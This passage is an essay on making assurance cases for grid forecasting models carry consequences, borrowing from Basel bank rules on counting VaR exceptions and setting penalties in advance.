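A sceptic may expect the model entry to become a formality. Every six months the forecasting team copies the old text, an engineer signs it, and the certificate looks more trustworthy than before. Some people who work on assurance share this worry. *Defeater Cards* acknowledges that superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters often undermine the evaluation of cases, and that people can manipulate even quantitative measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. The banks' experience also supports the worry. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, argued that the crisis had shown VaR exceptions cannot predict bank failures or distress.

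That last complaint asks too much of the test. Counting exceptions can show that a stated probability is wrong, as it did in the crisis, but predicting which bank will fail is a different task. Similarly, a count of load breaches can refute an η of 0.41% without predicting a blackout. The more general worry remains, because refuting a probability protects nobody if people don't change what they do in response.

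The bank rules offer the better reply. They count a missing figure as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing bad data. A published table sets the penalty for each number of exceptions, so a supervisor does not have to argue for it after a bad quarter. The grid's entry could work the same way. Under the Basel guidance, five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage instead of 99%, and a band about 13% wider would restore 99% coverage if results are normally distributed. A similar rule could require the operator to raise a 15% reserve to 17% after a fourth breach in a year, with a larger increase if big errors are more common than a normal distribution implies.

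Open defeaters also need a consequence. If the entry lists the missing heat-pump term for three years and nobody adds it to the model, the record is only storing known faults. The operator could set a deadline for each structural error, after which the horizon shortens until someone fixes the model or shows that the error is harmless.

Such rules cost money, and the people who pay will press for exceptions. The European relief may be justified if the test was failing good models. The relief also shows that regulators can suspend the consequences of a test when many desks fail it and competitors abroad face a softer version. An automatic rule makes a reluctant grid manager buy more reserve in January, but it doesn't stop a regulator from later raising the limit from four breaches to eight.
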